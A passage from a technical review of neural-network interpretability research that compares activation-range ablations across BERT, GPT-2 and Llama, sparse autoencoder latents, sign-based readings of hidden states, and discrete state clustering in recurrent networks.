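| 4σ | 2 | 27% | 7% |
| 6σ | 2 | 2% | practically 0 |

A gap like those in the 1995 plots would need the two topics' averages to be about 6σ apart. At 2σ, the averages are clearly different, but the plot has one peak and each topic's range contains most of the other's activations.

Haider and colleagues' measurements of overlap vary widely, although they describe the overlap between topics as minimal in their abstract. They compared every pair of 14 topics in a set of encyclopedia articles. The overlap was below 25% in 86% of the comparisons for BERT, 67% for GPT-2 and 27% for Llama. For texts that express different emotions, it was below 25% in 4% of Llama's comparisons and above 75% in 42%.

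BERT and GPT-2 had extra training to sort texts into these categories, while Llama did not. That training rewards a network for keeping the categories apart, so it may have produced some of the separation. Separation also varied by layer in GPT-2, where topics overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around the fifth or sixth of 12.

### Silencing part of a unit's range

For each topic, Haider and colleagues chose the neurons with the largest average activations and calculated the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation for that topic. Each neuron's range runs from 2.5 standard deviations below its mean to 2.5 above. To test the ranges, they set a neuron to zero whenever its activation fell inside its range and left it unchanged otherwise. For comparison, they also set the same neurons to zero for every input.

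If a range is specific to one topic, silencing it should lower accuracy on that topic but not on the others. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on news stories in four categories and on the encyclopedia articles.

| Model and texts | Target topic, whole neurons | Target topic, range only | Other topics, whole neurons | Other topics, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
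| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

For GPT-2 on the encyclopedia articles, the result was close to the ideal. In Llama, the only model with no extra training on the task, silencing the range did less damage than silencing whole neurons but still ruined many answers about other topics, so the ranges did not isolate a topic. Silencing ranges also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. For the news topics, it raised perplexity, which increases as predictions get worse, from 7.0 to 8.0, while silencing whole neurons raised it to 12.8.

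Some of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. A range of 2.5 standard deviations on each side covers almost 99% of the target topic's activations, so silencing that range is nearly the same as silencing the whole neuron for that topic. Other topics are damaged less because some of their activations fall outside the range. When the researchers varied the width, the damage to the target levelled off at about 2.4 standard deviations, while the damage to other topics kept growing. The levelling off is expected, because few of the target's activations lie beyond that point.

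Zero may also be a neuron's normal value for another topic. As with hidden unit 8 in the logic network, a more direct test would be to move the activation from one topic's range to another's and check whether the answer changes to match.

Haider and colleagues also read texts from different parts of a range. For one Llama neuron, texts near the mean for science and technology were about subjects such as computer chips. Texts near the upper edge of the range also mentioned business, and those near the lower edge mentioned world news or sport. However, they used another language model to pick out these themes, and gave it the topic labels and the position of each group of texts. The themes would be more convincing if the model had not had that information.

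These methods resemble banding analysis but do not seem to descend from it. None of the three papers, by La Rosa and colleagues, Haider and colleagues, and Pochinkov and colleagues, cites the value-unit papers, although Haider and colleagues cite La Rosa and colleagues. Banding analysis starts with the bands, whereas Haider and colleagues start with a topic and calculate its range. Their procedure gives every topic a range in every neuron, even when the ranges are almost identical.

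### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of dividing up the range of a polysemantic neuron, many researchers look for new units with clearer meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce a language model's hidden state by way of a much larger hidden layer. Its training keeps most units in that layer, called latents, at zero for any given token. The hope is that each latent will stand for one thing. If x is the hidden state, the latents f and the reconstruction x̂ are

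f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is here an activation function.

One common choice for σ, the JumpReLU, returns zero if its input is below a learned threshold and the unchanged input otherwise. A plot of such a latent's activations has a band at zero, a gap up to the threshold, and then a continuous spread. The activation function creates this gap regardless of what the latent responds to.

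Haider and colleagues also tested their ranges on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, choosing 59 of about 65,000 for each encyclopedia topic. Silencing these latents entirely reduced accuracy on other topics by 17.5 points, while silencing only the ranges reduced it by 9.8. The model's confidence in the target topic fell by almost the same amount either way. Other topics must therefore use these latents at levels outside the target's range. This result does not show whether a low activation means a weaker case of the same thing or something unrelated.

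Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that are active unusually often, on more than 10% of tokens. Many formed pairs whose two latents pointed in opposite directions. Each pair in effect represents a position along a single line through the space of hidden states, with one latent for each side. When the researchers removed the directions these latents covered and trained a new sparse autoencoder on what was left, it learned almost no frequent latents. The lines therefore seem to come from the language model itself.

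The two sides of a line can mean different things, but those meanings may depend on the text. In one document, one latent of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by pushing the hidden state towards one side while the model continued a text, then using another language model to judge which side's examples the continuation resembled. For several pairs, the push reliably moved the continuation towards the expected subject. The judgement was unclear in only 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same document, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. A researcher who pooled many documents before looking for a shared property, as banding analysis would require, could easily miss what each side meant.

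### Reading only the sign

Nalagatla proposes that the sign of each number in a hidden state carries the content, while its size carries only the confidence. This divides every dimension into two ranges that meet at zero and don't need a gap between them.

He first replaced every number in the final hidden state of four language models with 1 or −1, keeping its sign, and let the models choose the next token. The correct token, which the unaltered models almost always ranked first, remained first for 38% to 63% of the 200 prompts and in the top five for 60% to 93%. When he shuffled the signs, it never stayed in the top five. The signs hold much of the information, but the fall in first choices shows that the sizes of the numbers matter too.

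Next he took 175 categories, such as animals and emotions, with 50 example tokens for each. For every dimension, he calculated

AUC = (1 + p − q) / 2

where p is the share of the examples with a positive sign and q is that share for the whole vocabulary. (If the category goes with negative signs, p and q change places.) A value of 0.5 means that the sign is useless and 1 means that it separates the category perfectly. The best single dimension for a category averaged between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the model.

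That is not enough to give one dimension a readable band. Suppose a dimension is positive for 80% of the animal words and 20% of the vocabulary, which gives an AUC of 0.8. Of about 49,600 tokens on the positive side, only 40 would be animals from the list. Nalagatla raises the average AUC to between 0.975 and 0.993 by counting how many of a category's selected dimensions have the expected sign. This is coarse coding, as in the family-tree network.

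Combining signs works best when they are not redundant, and one dimension's sign was almost no help in predicting another's. Pairwise measurements cannot rule out relations among three or more dimensions, but a small neural network that could have used such relations recognized the categories no better than a weighted sum did.

He flipped the signs of a category's dimensions while each model was running, and this suppressed the concept in all four language models. A control matched for size had no effect, and neither did flipping an unrelated set of dimensions. The result supports the claim that the signs together represent the concept, but it does not show that any single dimension's sign represents it by itself.

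### Discrete states of many units

The closest parallel to the combinations of bands in the logic network is in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). Wu and colleagues took the idea from research on how people divide sequences into familiar chunks. They first trained small recurrent networks to predict the next character in sequences containing words such as ABCD. These networks read a sequence one character at a time and keep a hidden state between characters.

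They clustered each hidden unit's activations separately and replaced every activation with the number of its cluster, so a state of three units might become 2-0-1. Using a table that matched these codes to characters, they identified the current input perfectly in new test sequences. Each code is like a list of bands, one for each hidden unit. But these clusters are not evidence of gaps either, and a network that sees only a few characters in a few contexts has few states to distinguish.

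Wu and colleagues confirmed the meaning of these states by transplanting them. When they gave a network the state that normally followed A and then showed it B, it predicted C. When they gave it the state for B and then showed it C, it predicted D. They also taught a network the words ABCD and JKLMN before training it on a new word, ABCDLMN. Whenever the network read the D, they inserted the state it normally reached after JK, which led it to predict L and helped it learn the new word faster. Because they replaced the entire hidden state each time, the experiments do not show what any single unit's cluster contributed.

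Clustering every unit separately takes too much computing in a large language model, so the researchers started with a known word or concept. They averaged the hidden states at its occurrences and kept the dimensions that consistently stayed close to the average. They counted a new state as an instance of the concept if it was near enough to the average in those dimensions. The resulting regions for two concepts may overlap, and the researchers judged them by how often they detected the right tokens, not by whether empty space lay between them. They report that artificially producing these states changed how the models generated the associated concepts.

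Selecting dimensions this way has the same weakness as definite features. A dimension that hardly varies for any text will also stay close to its average for "cheese", so it will pass the test even if it has nothing to do with cheese. Wu and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing the tolerance that gives the most correct detections and the fewest false ones. Comparing each dimension's variation for the concept with its variation for ordinary text would remove more of these irrelevant dimensions.
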